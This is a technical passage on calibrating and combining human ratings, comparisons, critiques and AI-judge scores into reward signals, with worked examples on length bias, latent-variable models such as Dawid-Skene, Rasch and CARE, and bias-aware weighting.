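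Scale errors also occur in real trials. *Accelerometer measurement error in a randomized physical activity intervention trial* compared motion sensors with doubly labelled water in breast cancer survivors. The sensors' error did not differ between the two arms, but it still made the exercise programme look less effective than it was.

### Calibration coefficients as channel weights

When the regression includes several channels, the fitted coefficients are the channel weights. Each weight depends on how well its channel predicts the reference judgement after accounting for the other channels.

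Suppose quality r and length L are independent, each with a variance of 1. Ratings reward length and critique scores don't, but critique scores are noisier:

rating = r + 0.6·L + e₁, with noise variance 0.5

critique score = r + e₂, with noise variance 1.5

The ratings have a variance of 1 + 0.36 + 0.5 = 1.86, the critique scores have a variance of 2.5, and their covariance with each other and with r is 1. If the developer leaves length out, least squares chooses the weights that satisfy

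1.86·w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 2.5·w₂ = 1

which are 0.41 for ratings and 0.24 for critique scores. The corrected score still pays 0.41·0.6 = 0.25 for each unit of length. With length in the equation, the weights become 0.55 and 0.18, with a coefficient of −0.33 on length. The ratings still bring in 0.55·0.6 = 0.33 per unit of length, and the new coefficient removes exactly that amount.

| Method | Weight on ratings | Weight on critiques | Coefficient on length | Paid per unit of quality | Paid per unit of length |
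|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.50 | 0.50 | – | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Calibration without length | 0.41 | 0.24 | – | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Calibration with length | 0.55 | 0.18 | −0.33 | 0.73 | 0 |

Calibration without length is arguably worse than no calibration. It predicts quality slightly better than the plain average does, explaining 65% of the variance compared with 63%. But the effect on a language model in training depends on how much the score rewards length relative to quality, and that ratio is 0.25/0.65 = 0.38 here, compared with 0.30 for the plain average. Least squares minimizes the total error, so it gives more weight to the ratings, which have less noise but more length bias. Including length in the regression corrects for that bias, and the ratings then get three times the weight of the critique scores because they have a third of the noise.

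These weights are exact only with unlimited validation data. With 175 expert judgements free of random error, the effect of length on the calibrated scores has a standard error of about 0.04. The scores could easily still rise or fall by 0.08 with each unit of length, and this error would apply to every item.

The equation also can't remove the effects of nuisance features that the developer hasn't measured. If a confident tone raises the ratings and nobody has recorded tone, its effect stays in the scores unless tone happens to correlate with length.

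A correction similar to the one for length has worked for energy intake. *Trends in body mass index and energy intake* compares reported intake with a biomarker, doubly labelled water, in 25 studies. Reported intake averaged 1,988 kilocalories a day and the biomarker 2,492, and the gap widened with body mass. Calibration raised the reported average to 2,382, still below the biomarker average, and weakened the gap's relationship with body mass.

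### When length has real value

A developer might be tempted to remove every trace of length from the scores. This would be a mistake if longer answers are really more useful. Suppose r = q + 0.3·L, where q is the part of quality that has nothing to do with length, again with a variance of 1. Ratings still overpay for length by 0.6, and critique scores follow r apart from their noise. Calibration now gives weights of 0.55 and 0.18 and a coefficient of −0.25 on length. The negative sign does not mean that length is bad. When we add up the three contributions, the corrected score is

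r̂ = 0.73·q + 0.30·L + noise

so it pays the full 0.30 that length is worth. Stripping out everything correlated with length would have reduced this to zero.

However, the equation does not show whether length is useful or the experts merely like it. If experts also overvalue length by 0.2, the corrected scores add 0.50 per unit of length. The developer has to prevent this when choosing the reference standard, for instance by asking the experts to judge shortened versions of some answers.

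The corrected score also overvalues length relative to q. The true relative value is 0.30, but in the corrected score it is 0.30/0.73 = 0.41. This happens because the calibration equation contains length exactly but q only through noisy feedback, so length keeps its full value while the estimates of q are pulled towards the average. That is sensible for guessing the quality of a single answer, but a reward model reads the text and can detect much of q for itself. If we train it on r̂, it learns that q is worth 0.73 and length is worth 0.30, and a language model trained on its scores will give up too much quality for length.

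### Training on predicted outcomes

Lee and Chen (2026), in *Outcome-Calibrated Regression and Predicted Outcome-Based Inference*, analyse this shrinkage for ordinary regression. Predictions are correct on average among items with the same predictors but not among items with the same true value, so the best items get scores that are too low and the worst get scores that are too high. Regressing the predictions on an outside variable then gives R² times the true coefficient, where R² is the share of the variance that the predictions explain. *Measuring human capital with social media data and machine learning* reports that a model predicting years of schooling from Twitter data also overpredicted low values and underpredicted high ones.

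As a remedy, Lee and Chen propose fitting the regression under the constraint that predictions rise one for one with the true outcome, which amounts to stretching the predictions away from their mean by a factor of 1/R². If length has no real value, stretching works, because the corrected score is 0.73·r plus noise and only its scale is wrong. It doesn't help when length is worth 0.3, because stretching multiplies the score's weights on q and length by the same factor, so their ratio stays at 0.41. Lee and Chen's proof assumes that the later variable is related to the predictions only through the true outcome, and a variable that is itself in the calibration equation breaks this assumption.

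Leaving a feature out of the equation can do more damage. Suppose experts deduct a full point from tax answers that use last year's thresholds, but ordinary raters and critics don't notice the error. If the calibration equation contains only ratings, critique scores and length, and outdated answers are otherwise like the rest, their corrected scores will be no lower than those of other answers. A reward model trained on these scores won't learn to penalise outdated thresholds, even though the expert judgements used for calibration included the deduction. Adding a marker for outdated thresholds to the equation would restore the full deduction, provided the validation sample includes enough such answers.

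Statisticians have studied this problem for machine predictions in general. Wang, McCormick and Leek (2020), in *Methods for correcting inference based on outcomes predicted by machine learning*, showed that analysing predicted outcomes as if they were real data can produce extreme bias. Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, add that bias can persist even when predictions and true values are highly correlated. Wang, McCormick and Leek proposed modelling how true outcomes relate to predictions in the labelled data, then using that model to correct the rest. This is close to regression calibration with the prediction as the only channel. *A Moment-Based Generalization to Post-Prediction Inference* explains that the linear version is biased unless the remaining prediction error is uncorrelated with the variables in the later analysis. In the tax example it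 is correlated, because the error is one point larger for outdated answers.

One solution is to remove the bias without shrinking the scores. The developer turns the regression round and explains each channel by the reference judgement and length:

W = a + c·reference + d·L + error

and then uses (W − a − d·L)/c as the corrected score. In the example, this recovers a d of 0.6 for ratings and 0 for critique scores. Weighting the two corrected channels by 0.75 and 0.25, in line with their noise, gives q + 0.30·L plus noise, with the right relative price. Nab and colleagues use the same kind of correction for the outcomes of trials. It needs a more accurate reference, though. The reference is now a predictor, so random error in the experts' judgements attenuates c and distorts d, whereas in regression calibration it only reduces precision. A channel with c near zero also makes the division unstable.

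Another solution is to correct the reward model's coefficients instead of the scores:

corrected coefficients = coefficients from r̂ on all items + coefficients from (reference − r̂) on the validation sample

In the example, the corrected scores give 0.73 for q and 0.30 for length. The gaps between reference and prediction give 0.27 for q and 0 for length. Adding these gives the correct values, 1 and 0.30. This is prediction-powered estimation applied to a regression. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (Motwani and Witten, 2023) shows that it gives valid confidence intervals however poor the predictions are, whereas the method of Wang, McCormick and Leek is valid only under strong conditions that rarely hold.

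These results concern regressions that relate an outcome to a set of covariates. A neural reward model has far more parameters than a validation sample has items, so correcting it feature by feature could add more error through noise than it removes by reducing bias. A developer can still apply the correction to a few features that seem risky, such as length, tone and outdated facts.

Multiple imputation, another option, replaces each missing reference judgement with several random draws from its estimated distribution, given the feedback and the features of the answer. Shaw and Shepherd (2026), in *Methods to address measurement error in both Outcome and Covariates*, recommend it for medical records, which contain errors in both causes and outcomes. They warn that the imputation model must be correct and that a small validation sample may not be enough to fit it well. Leaving outdated thresholds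 out of that model would cause the same bias as before.

### Turning comparisons and demonstrations into scores

Comparisons and demonstrations have to be converted to numbers before they can be used in a regression. The conversions below come from the formulas for each channel, not from experiments with human feedback.

When the same answers appear in many comparisons, a Bradley-Terry model gives each answer a score that can enter the equation like a rating. Often each answer appears in only one comparison, and it is then simpler to calibrate pairs:

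reference(A) − reference(B) = w₁·choice + w₂·(difference in ratings) + v·(difference in length) + error

Here choice is +1 if the rater picked A and −1 if they picked B. The equation needs no constant if the developer assigns the labels A and B at random.

Suppose A is equally likely to be one unit better or one unit worse than B. A rater with β = 1 picks the better answer 73% of the time, so if the rater picks A, the expected difference between A and B rises from 0 to 0.73 − 0.27 = 0.46. If three such raters independently pick A, it rises to 0.91, which is about twice as much rather than three times, so the regression should not treat the effect of the number of votes as linear.

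Suppose the raters now have a length bias of 0.4 and B is one unit longer than A. The expected difference is 0.53 in favour of A if they pick A, and 0.39 in favour of B if they pick B. The pair equation reproduces both numbers with a weight of 0.46 on the choice and a coefficient of −0.07 on length. A choice of the shorter answer counts for more because the rater made it despite the bias.

For demonstrations, the developer can fit a reward function to the demonstrations alone and use its score for each item as another predictor. The developer can then choose covariates based on the demonstrators' known errors. For example, the myopic robot driver led the learner to give the left corridor a bonus worth 2.4 minutes. Calibration can subtract this bonus if the equation includes a marker for routes through that corridor and the reference judgements include some of those routes.

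For written answers, a natural score is the log-probability that a language model trained on the demonstrations assigns to the text. This score falls as the answer gets longer. If each token contributes −2 on average, an answer of 100 tokens scores −200 and an equally typical answer of 200 tokens scores −400. Dividing by the number of tokens removes most of this effect, and adding length as a variable in the calibration equation can correct for the rest.

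Whichever conversion the developer uses, the model that produces the scores should not have been trained on the validation items. Otherwise its scores will be more accurate on those items than elsewhere, and the regression will give the scores too much weight. The usual safeguard is cross-fitting, in which the developer divides the data into parts and scores each part with a model trained on the others.

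### Causal Judge Evaluation

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) applies calibration to AI judges. It aims to estimate the average quality of a model's answers, not to train a reward model, so shrinkage of individual scores matters less. The method, CJE, first fits a smooth curve that predicts the reference score from the judge's score and the length of the answer, and ranks the answers by this prediction. It then fits an isotonic regression, whose values stay as close as possible to the reference scores without ever decreasing along the ranking. If four ranked answers have reference scores of 0.4, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.9, isotonic regression averages the two that are out of order and returns 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.9, leaving the overall mean unchanged.

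In the main experiment, five versions of a language model, one of them deliberately unhelpful, answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4.1-nano was the cheap judge, and GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, supplied the reference. On a scale from 0 to 1, with results averaged over many sample sizes:

| Scores used | Typical error in a model's average | Pairs of models ranked correctly |
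|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | 0.083 | 90.9% |
| Calibrated on judge score | 0.022 | 91.8% |
| Calibrated on judge score and length | 0.026 | 94.4% |

Calibration removed most of the error in the averages. Adding length to the calibration improved the ranking but not the averages. The ranking column includes the unhelpful version, which the error column excludes. Because the reference was another AI model, the experiment could not detect a bias toward length that both models share.

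Uncertainty in the calibration made little difference in the fibre study, but here it accounted for about 90% of the variance with 1,000 answers and 50 reference scores. Intervals that ignored this uncertainty contained the true average 21% of the time instead of 95%. Landesberg and Narayan restored the correct coverage by refitting the calibration on resampled data and adding the average gap between reference and prediction, the correction used in prediction-powered estimation.

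A calibration fitted on one model's answers also failed on the unhelpful model, overestimating its average score by 0.31 even though the prompts were the same. Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting 50 to 200 reference scores for each new model and checking that the average gap between calibrated and reference scores is close to zero before reporting the model's quality.

A separate experiment compared CJE with the Rogan-Gladen correction on 9,999 preference pairs from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Both methods' 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, but CJE's typical error was 0.004, compared with 0.061 for Rogan-Gladen at its best threshold, and its intervals were nine times narrower. CJE was more precise partly because it uses the judge's full score, while Rogan-Gladen reduces the score to a yes or no and then divides by a Youden's J of about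 0.4. Prediction-powered estimation also beats Rogan-Gladen with weak judges, so the comparison does not show how much of CJE's gain comes from regression.

CJE's advantage over Rogan-Gladen depends on calibration data with the same mix of wins and losses as the test data. Landesberg and Narayan varied the share of wins in the calibration data while keeping it at about 51% in the test data. With 30% wins in the calibration data, CJE's estimate was 0.14 too low, and with 70% it was 0.14 too high. Rogan-Gladen's estimates stayed within 0.007 of the truth on average. When the mixes matched, CJE was more accurate in this experiment, with an error of 0.009 compared with 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen.

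The bias comes from shrinkage. A weak judge's scores carry little information about any one pair, so the calibrated scores stay close to the average of the calibration data. Lowering that average by 21 points, from 51% to 30%, lowered the estimate by 14 points, so about two thirds of the estimate came from the calibration average and a third from the judge's scores on the new data. The calibration average would count for even more with a weaker judge.

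## Estimating quality when there is no reference standard

Regression calibration needs expert judgements for at least some of the answers. A developer may have none, because specialists cost too much or don't exist for the task, as with judging whether a joke is funny. Latent-variable models can be used instead. They treat the target reward as a hidden quantity and use the way the feedback channels vary together to estimate how well each one measures it. Because agreement among the channels replaces the reference standard, an error they share can easily be counted as quality.

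### Three channels are just enough

Suppose three channels each give every answer a score W = a + c·r + e, with their own offset, scale and random error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the target reward, this is a one-factor model, in which a single hidden factor produces all the agreement. Call the correlation between a channel and the target reward its validity, ρ, and write r₁₂ for the correlation between channels 1 and 2. Then

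r₁₂ = ρ₁·ρ₂, r₁₃ = ρ₁·ρ₃ and r₂₃ = ρ₂·ρ₃

Two channels give one known correlation and two unknown validities. A correlation of 0.6 could come from two channels that each have a validity of 0.77, or from a perfect channel and one with a validity of 0.6. Adding a third channel gives three known correlations and three unknown validities.

| Channels | Observed correlations | Unknown validities | Correlations left over for checking |
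|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | One too few |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives

ρ₁ = √(r₁₂·r₁₃/r₂₃)

and the other two validities follow in the same way. Nutrition researchers call this the method of triads and typically apply it to a questionnaire, a food diary or recall, and a biomarker.

Suppose channel 1 is scores fitted to comparisons, channel 2 is ratings and channel 3 is scores derived from critiques. If the correlations are r₁₂ = 0.6, r₁₃ = 0.5 and r₂₃ = 0.4, the validities are √(0.6·0.5/0.4) = 0.87 for comparisons, 0.69 for ratings and 0.58 for critiques.

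These estimates need a fair amount of data. With 100 answers, the standard error of r₂₃ is about 0.08, and lowering r₂₃ by that much would raise the validity of comparisons from 0.87 to 0.97. Also, adding a constant to all of a channel's scores doesn't change its correlations, so the method can't show whether all the channels are too generous.

### When two channels share a bias

Now suppose that comparisons and ratings both favour long answers, and that this accounts for 0.2 of their correlation of 0.6. Only the remaining 0.4 reflects the target reward, and the same formulas give different validities:

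| Channel | Validity assuming independent errors | True validity |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| Ratings | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Critiques | 0.58 | 0.71 |

The shared error raises the estimated validity of the two biased channels and lowers that of the clean one. If the developer combined the channels by least squares using these wrong validities, critiques would get 15% of the weight instead of 45%. The biomarker studies found that questionnaires and dietary recalls also share errors, so a triad of the two and a biomarker overstates the validity of both self-reports.

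The three observed correlations fit the one-factor model perfectly, so the fit cannot reveal a problem. The only clear sign of one is an impossible value from the formula. If r₂₃ were 0.25, for example, the validity of comparisons would be 1.10. Even such a value could be due to chance in a small sample.

A fourth channel lets the developer check whether the errors are independent. If they all are, r₁₂·r₃₄, r₁₃·r₂₄ and r₁₄·r₂₃ are equal, because each is the product of all four validities. Suppose the fourth channel records whether users had to ask their question again, and that it has independent errors and a validity of 0.6. In the example, the products are then 0.25, 0.17 and 0.17, so the developer can see that something is wrong with the first pair of correlations. But the correlations fit equally well whether comparisons and ratings share an error or critiques and repeated questions do.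 To choose between these explanations, the developer needs to know something about how each channel's errors arise.

### Yes-or-no labels

The Dawid-Skene model of 1979 applies the same idea to categories, such as whether an answer contains an error. It gives each rater a sensitivity and a specificity. The usual algorithm starts from the majority label for each answer and then repeats two steps:

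1. Estimate every rater's error rates, treating the current labels as true.
2. Recalculate the probability of each answer's true label, giving more weight to raters with low error rates.

With two categories, three raters are again just enough. They can produce eight patterns of labels, and because the patterns' shares must add up to one, only seven of those shares are independent. That matches the seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the share of faulty answers. The model also works only if most raters are better than chance, because reversing every true label and every error rate would fit the data equally well.

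Estimating raters' accuracy from how often they agree requires their errors to be independent once the true label is fixed, and this fails when some answers are harder to judge than others. Suppose half the answers are easy and half are hard, and raters are right 90% of the time on the easy ones and 60% on the hard ones. Their average accuracy is 75%, but two raters agree 67% of the time, which would imply an accuracy of 79% if every answer were equally hard. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) addresses this by adding terms for how difficult each item is, how well it separates good raters from poor ones, and how easily raters can guess the label.

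With AI judges, the Dawid-Skene model's performance can vary a lot from one dataset to another. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six datasets with panels of small AI judges. It beat a simple majority vote on three of them, for instance by 71% to 60% at predicting which of two summaries people preferred. It lost on the other three, including two datasets of human preferences about helpfulness and safety, where it scored 55% and the majority vote scored 70%. Shared errors could explain those losses, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

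A developer with only two raters or tests can use the Hui-Walter model of 1980, which came from medical diagnosis. It needs two groups of items with different proportions of faulty items. Each group gives a two-by-two table of results with three independent numbers, so the two tables give six numbers for six unknowns. The unknowns are the sensitivity and specificity of each rater or test and the proportion of faulty items in each group.

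The count works only if each test has the same error rates in both groups and the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose a reviewer and an AI judge are each right 80% of the time, and both check one batch with 20% faulty answers and another with 60%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the model estimates that each is right 91% of the time. Equal error rates are also hard to guarantee. It would be natural to group answers by the language model that wrote them, but a judge's error rates can differ widely between models, as they did in Fiedler's biology test.

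### Separating quality from severity

When many raters use the same scale, the many-facet Rasch model separates the quality of an answer from the severity of its rater. Educational researchers developed it for marking exams. It describes the odds of each mark k compared with the mark just below it:

log[P(k)/P(k − 1)] = quality − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

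Suppose an answer has a quality of 1, the criterion has a difficulty of 0 and the threshold for a 5 is 0.5. A rater with a severity of 0 is 1.6 times as likely to give a 5 as a 4, while a rater with a severity of 1 is 0.6 times as likely.

The model can separate rater severity from answer quality only if raters mark some of the same answers. If two raters have 50 answers in common, the gap between their marks on those answers shows the difference in their severity. But the model can't detect leniency that all raters share, because adding one unit to every rater's severity and to every answer's quality leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

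Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied the model to real human ratings that OpenAI had collected. Fifteen trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. In the raw averages, T5 scored higher than the other language models, and the best model trained with human feedback was third. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked above both T5 and the summaries written by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish attribute the lower raw scores of one of these two models to severe raters who also tended to use the middle of the scale.

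This explanation is not entirely convincing. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, so a consistently harsh rater would have lowered every source's average about equally. The researchers also fitted the model to each source separately, because they could not estimate a joint version, and separate fits may not put quality on the same scale. No independent measure of quality shows that the new ranking is better. The researchers call the analysis a proof of concept.

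The standard model also assumes that all raters are equally consistent and that each rater's severity stays constant, as Mignemi, Martinková and Paganin (2026) note in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*. Their extension lets consistency differ between raters, gives each rater a separate bias for each item rated, and allows a score to depend on the quality of the previous item. It also allows for raters becoming sharper or more tired as they work. These additions would help with the drift that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect, but they treat biases as particular to each rater. If every rater liked long answers, the model would still attribute some of the effect of length to quality.

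### What Rasch models reveal about AI judges

AI judges can differ greatly in severity even when their scores correlate similarly with human scores. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, the AI judges of Brazilian essays differed widely in severity, but their correlations with human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. Human scores set the zero point of the severity scale because agreement among the AI judges could not. Asking the same judge to score again made its scores more stable, but in most tests they were still not accurate enough to match a second trained person. Calibrating against 30–100 human-scored essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove.

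Severity may also depend on the instructions. *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026) reports that changing the scoring protocol moved four AI raters' average scores by 22 to 46 points on a 100-point scale. A correction based on severity under one protocol would therefore work poorly under another. AI raters do not always differ from people in severity, though. In *Judging the Judges*, a 2026 study of English essays, an AI rater was about as severe overall as a human expert.

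Two audits fitted a Rasch model to AI ratings alone, as a developer without human scores would have to. In *Rating the Raters*, the resulting ranking of social media comments by hatefulness correlated at 0.92 with the human-based ranking. The scales differed at the severe end, where AI models needed stronger evidence before reporting dehumanisation, violence or calls for genocide. The AI models also agreed well with each other about violence, but a comment did not consistently have to be more violent to earn the next higher response. High agreement therefore did not mean that the scale worked.

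*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker match between AI and human estimates of quality for 1,600 news summaries. The researchers fitted one Rasch model to ratings from 17 AI judges and another to ratings from eight people, and the two sets of estimates had a correlation of 0.37. The AI estimates scored higher on the models' own measure of reliability, at 0.95 against 0.86, but that measure rises with the number of judges and cannot detect an error they share. The correlation reached 0.69 when the researchers kept only the three human experts and the seven larger AI models.

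Cong and colleagues also measured how far human and AI ratings departed from the model's predictions on each summary and criterion. The human and AI departures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.15. AI judges had more trouble with factual consistency, while people had more trouble with coherence, so disagreement among AI judges is a poor guide to which answers people will find hard to judge.

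### CARE

A model with one hidden factor treats everything that judges share as quality. CARE, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, adds hidden factors for shared biases, which they call confounders. With quality Q and one confounder C, such as length, a judge's score is roughly

score = c·Q + d·C + error

where each judge has its own c and d. The version for continuous scores works as follows:

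1. It computes the precision matrix Θ, the inverse of the judges' covariance matrix. An entry of zero means that two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other judges' scores are known.
2. It splits Θ into S − L. The matrix S is sparse, meaning mostly zeros, and contains direct links between particular judges, such as two versions of one model. The matrix L has low rank, meaning that a few patterns generate it, one for each hidden factor.
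3. It takes the strongest pattern in L as quality.
4. It weights the judges by how strongly they are linked to that factor.

To find the split, the algorithm minimises

½·‖Θ − (S − L)‖² + γ·(‖S‖₁ + τ·‖L‖∗)

The first term keeps the split close to the data. The penalty ‖S‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of S, and it keeps most of those entries at zero. The penalty ‖L‖∗ is the sum of the singular values of L, and it keeps the number of hidden factors small. The constants γ and τ control the two penalties.

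The split alone does not identify the factors, because different mixtures of quality and length can produce the same L. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume that the factors affect the judges in orthogonal patterns, so that knowing which judges track quality does not help predict which ones favour length. Real biases probably overlap more than that. The researchers prove that small violations of this assumption cause small errors, and they add an adjustment that subtracts the weights of the other factors. In a simulation, the adjustment helped when the patterns overlapped and hurt slightly when they did not.

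The tensor version deals with this ambiguity by using more than correlations. It applies when the hidden quantities have two values, for example when an answer is good or bad and long or short. The algorithm uses S to divide the judges into three groups with no direct links between them. For every combination of three judges, one from each group, it multiplies their scores and averages the product over all answers. These averages form a three-dimensional table, or tensor. Under certain conditions, only one set of components can produce that table, with one component for each combination of quality and confounder. This resembles the method of triads, with groups of judges in place of channels. The tensor version does not work when every variable is normally distributed, because the triple products then carry no information.

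### How much CARE improves on simpler methods

Zhao and colleagues tested CARE on 12 benchmarks with panels of 11 to 20 AI judges, and report error reductions of up to 26.8%. The 26.8% reduction is relative to a majority vote on UltraFeedback, where CARE's error was 8% lower than the best rival method's. Across the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE's error was between 3% and 25% lower than the best rival's.

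On the other six datasets, which had yes-or-no labels or preferences, one of the two CARE versions had the highest accuracy in five cases, but it wasn't always the same version. The tensor version correctly predicted people's preferences between summaries 81% of the time, compared with 72% for the best rival method and 70% for the other CARE version. On a dataset of Reddit preferences, the tensor version was right 70% of the time and the other version 54%, which was worse than a majority vote. A developer without trusted labels would have had difficulty choosing between the two versions.

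The researchers had such labels and reserved 15% of each dataset, or 750 answers in a dataset of 5,000, for choosing the strength of the penalties. So the tuning in these experiments used a reference standard, although CARE's equations do not require one. A developer with 750 trusted labels could instead calibrate the judges directly by regression, but the study did not compare CARE with that approach.

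### Which hidden factor is quality?

On real data, taking the strongest factor as quality worked well. In all six datasets with numerical scores, it gave a lower error than any other factor the method found, although in two of them the method found no other usable factor. Another test added two artificial judges that responded to length or certain words. The length-sensitive judge had a loading (the strength of its link to a factor) of 0.74 on the second factor and only 0.10 on the first, which is consistent with the first factor being quality. But two human raters in the same panel had loadings of just 0.34 on the first factor, while the highest AI judge reached 0.80. Individual human ratings are noisy, which could explain the gap, but the factor might also reflect what AI judges score highly more than what people value.

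The rule fails when the shared bias is stronger than the signal about quality. Zhao and colleagues simulated 36 scores for each item, of which 24 depended only on a confounder, 9 only on quality and 3 on both. As they strengthened the confounder, the accuracy of the simpler methods and the version of CARE that uses this rule fell towards chance. The tensor version stayed accurate, but they had given it the correct grouping of the scores and used a small labelled sample to identify which of its components reflected quality.

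A developer can have people rate a small random sample of answers, then pick the factor that agrees best with their ratings rather than the strongest factor. Zhao and colleagues call this set of ratings an anchor set. The method takes far fewer labels than estimating every judge's error. If the quality factor has a correlation of 0.7 with the human ratings and the length factor has a correlation of 0.2, 50 answers are enough to separate them by about three standard errors. If the people who rate the anchor set share the judges' bias, the developer may still pick the wrong factor.

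Using anchors to pick out the quality factor cannot help if no factor represents quality alone. Suppose every judge's score is Q + 0.5·L plus independent noise, where quality Q and length L are unrelated and have equal variance. All the judges then over-reward length in the same proportion, and the factor model yields a single factor, Q + 0.5·L. This factor has a correlation of 0.89 with true quality, so a developer who checked it against accurate human ratings would probably be satisfied, but a language model trained on it would still learn to write long answers. The developer has to regress the human ratings on the factor and length, as in regression calibration.

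### Comparisons for order, ratings for scale

Human feedback can also supply anchors without a separate group of experts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 specialists judge 150 Chinese paintings. Each specialist worked on one of three categories, with five specialists and 50 paintings in each. They rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. After a two-day break, the same people compared 612 pairs of paintings from their category on the same criteria, with ties allowed. Because the people, paintings and criteria were the same, they can't explain a difference between the ratings and the comparisons.

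The specialists agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when everyone produces the same ranking, averaged 0.80 for comparisons and 0.70 for ratings. The specialists always did the comparisons second, so familiarity with the paintings may have contributed. When the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons of the same 612 pairs, chance-corrected agreement was still higher for the direct comparisons (0.37) than for the converted ratings (0.31).

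Comparisons alone do not provide a common zero, so Zhao and colleagues let them determine the order of the paintings and used ratings to fix the scale:

1. For each category and criterion, they chose three to six anchor paintings with average ratings near 2, 3 or 4 on which the specialists agreed closely.
2. They computed scores from the comparisons with the Elo system used in chess. A painting that beat an equally rated one typically gained 16 points, and the loser dropped 16.
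3. After each pass through the comparisons, they moved every anchor 15% of the way towards the Elo score that matched its rating.
4. They converted the final Elo scores q to the 1–5 scale with the formula 1 + 4·σ(a·q + b), choosing a and b to fit the anchors.

As a check, they repeated the procedure with a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. The two sets of scores differed by 0.16 points on average with anchor ratings and 0.28 without them, so the anchor ratings made the scale less dependent on the choice of algorithm. But both algorithms used the same comparisons and anchor ratings from the same specialists, so their agreement does not show that the scores are accurate. If the specialists overvalued a fashionable style in both their comparisons and their anchor ratings, the final scores for items in that style would be too high.

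The comparisons also took more of the specialists' time, about 108 hours against seven for the ratings. One specialist's comparisons took about seven hours, and the resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.86 with the full comparison panel's. Three specialists' ratings took about an hour and a half in total, and their ranking had a correlation of 0.91 with the full rating panel's. These correlations are measured against different rankings, but they suggest that, for a fixed amount of specialists' time, ratings from more people might have given an equally stable order. The fusion makes little use of the ratings, because only the anchors' ratings enter the final scores.

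## Computing weights that count bias as well as variance

In the study of Chinese paintings, comparisons set the order and a few ratings set the scale, but the procedure did not account for how wrong each kind of judgement might be. A developer with even a rough idea of each channel's bias can use a short formula to calculate weights that account for it. Estimating the biases is harder, and medical statisticians have worked on that problem for much longer than reward-learning researchers have.

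### The weights with the smallest error

Suppose a developer wants to know how much better an assistant's detailed answers to tax questions are than its brief ones, in points on a five-point scale. Ordinary raters have made plenty of comparisons, which the developer has converted into points, and tax advisers have rated a few answers of each kind. Each channel k gives an estimate

xₖ = θ + bₖ + eₖ

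where θ is the real difference in target reward, bₖ is the channel's bias and eₖ is its random error. The developer multiplies each estimate by a weight wₖ and adds the results. The weights sum to one, so the combined estimate rises by a full point when θ does. (Calibration coefficients need not sum to one, which is why calibrated scores shrink towards the average.) The combined estimate then has

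mean squared error = (wᵀb)² + wᵀVw = wᵀMw, with M = V + bbᵀ

The matrix V contains the variances and covariances of the random errors, and the entry of bbᵀ for channels j and k is bⱼ·bₖ. At the minimum, moving a little weight from one channel to another makes no difference to the error, so all the entries of Mw must be equal. Since the weights also sum to one,

w = M⁻¹1 / (1ᵀM⁻¹1)

where 1 is a column of ones, and the error at these weights is 1/(1ᵀM⁻¹1). Inverse-variance weights, the usual choice, come from the same formula with V in place of M, so they ignore bias.

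Suppose the comparisons have a variance of 0.01 and a bias of 0.3, because raters prefer longer answers. The advisers' ratings have a variance of 0.05 and no bias. If the random errors are unrelated, M has 0.01 + 0.3² = 0.10 and 0.05 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The weights are then proportional to 1/0.10 = 10 for the comparisons and 1/0.05 = 20 for the advisers' ratings.

| Method | Weight on comparisons | Mean squared error |
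|---|---|---|
| Comparisons alone | 1 | 0.100 |
| Inverse-variance weights | 0.83 | 0.071 |
| Ratings alone | 0 | 0.050 |
| Weights that count bias | 0.33 | 0.033 |

Inverse-variance weighting is worse than ignoring the comparisons. Giving the comparisons a weight of 0.33 removes a third of the error that the ratings would have alone. Even if the developer misjudges the bias, this weight is still better than using the ratings alone as long as the true bias is below 0.49, whereas the inverse-variance weight is better only below 0.24.

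Mean squared error is a sensible criterion for a single reward parameter like this one, because a wrong value for detail in the reward model will distort the training of a language model whether the error came from bias or from noise.

### Which feedback to buy next

We can use the same numbers to decide where to spend more money. Unlimited further comparisons would lower the error only from 0.033 to 0.032, because they would remove the comparisons' variance of 0.01 but leave their squared bias of 0.09. Doubling the number of ratings would lower the error to 0.020.

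For smaller purchases, lowering channel k's diagonal entry in M by a small amount δ lowers the combined error by about wₖ²·δ. Suppose each judgement has a variance of 1, which means the developer has 100 comparisons and 20 ratings. Another comparison lowers the error by about 0.00001, and another rating lowers it by about 0.0011. The rating is the better purchase unless it costs more than 100 times as much. Choosing queries by information gain could give a different answer, because that calculation assumes the model of the rater is correct and leaves out the bias.

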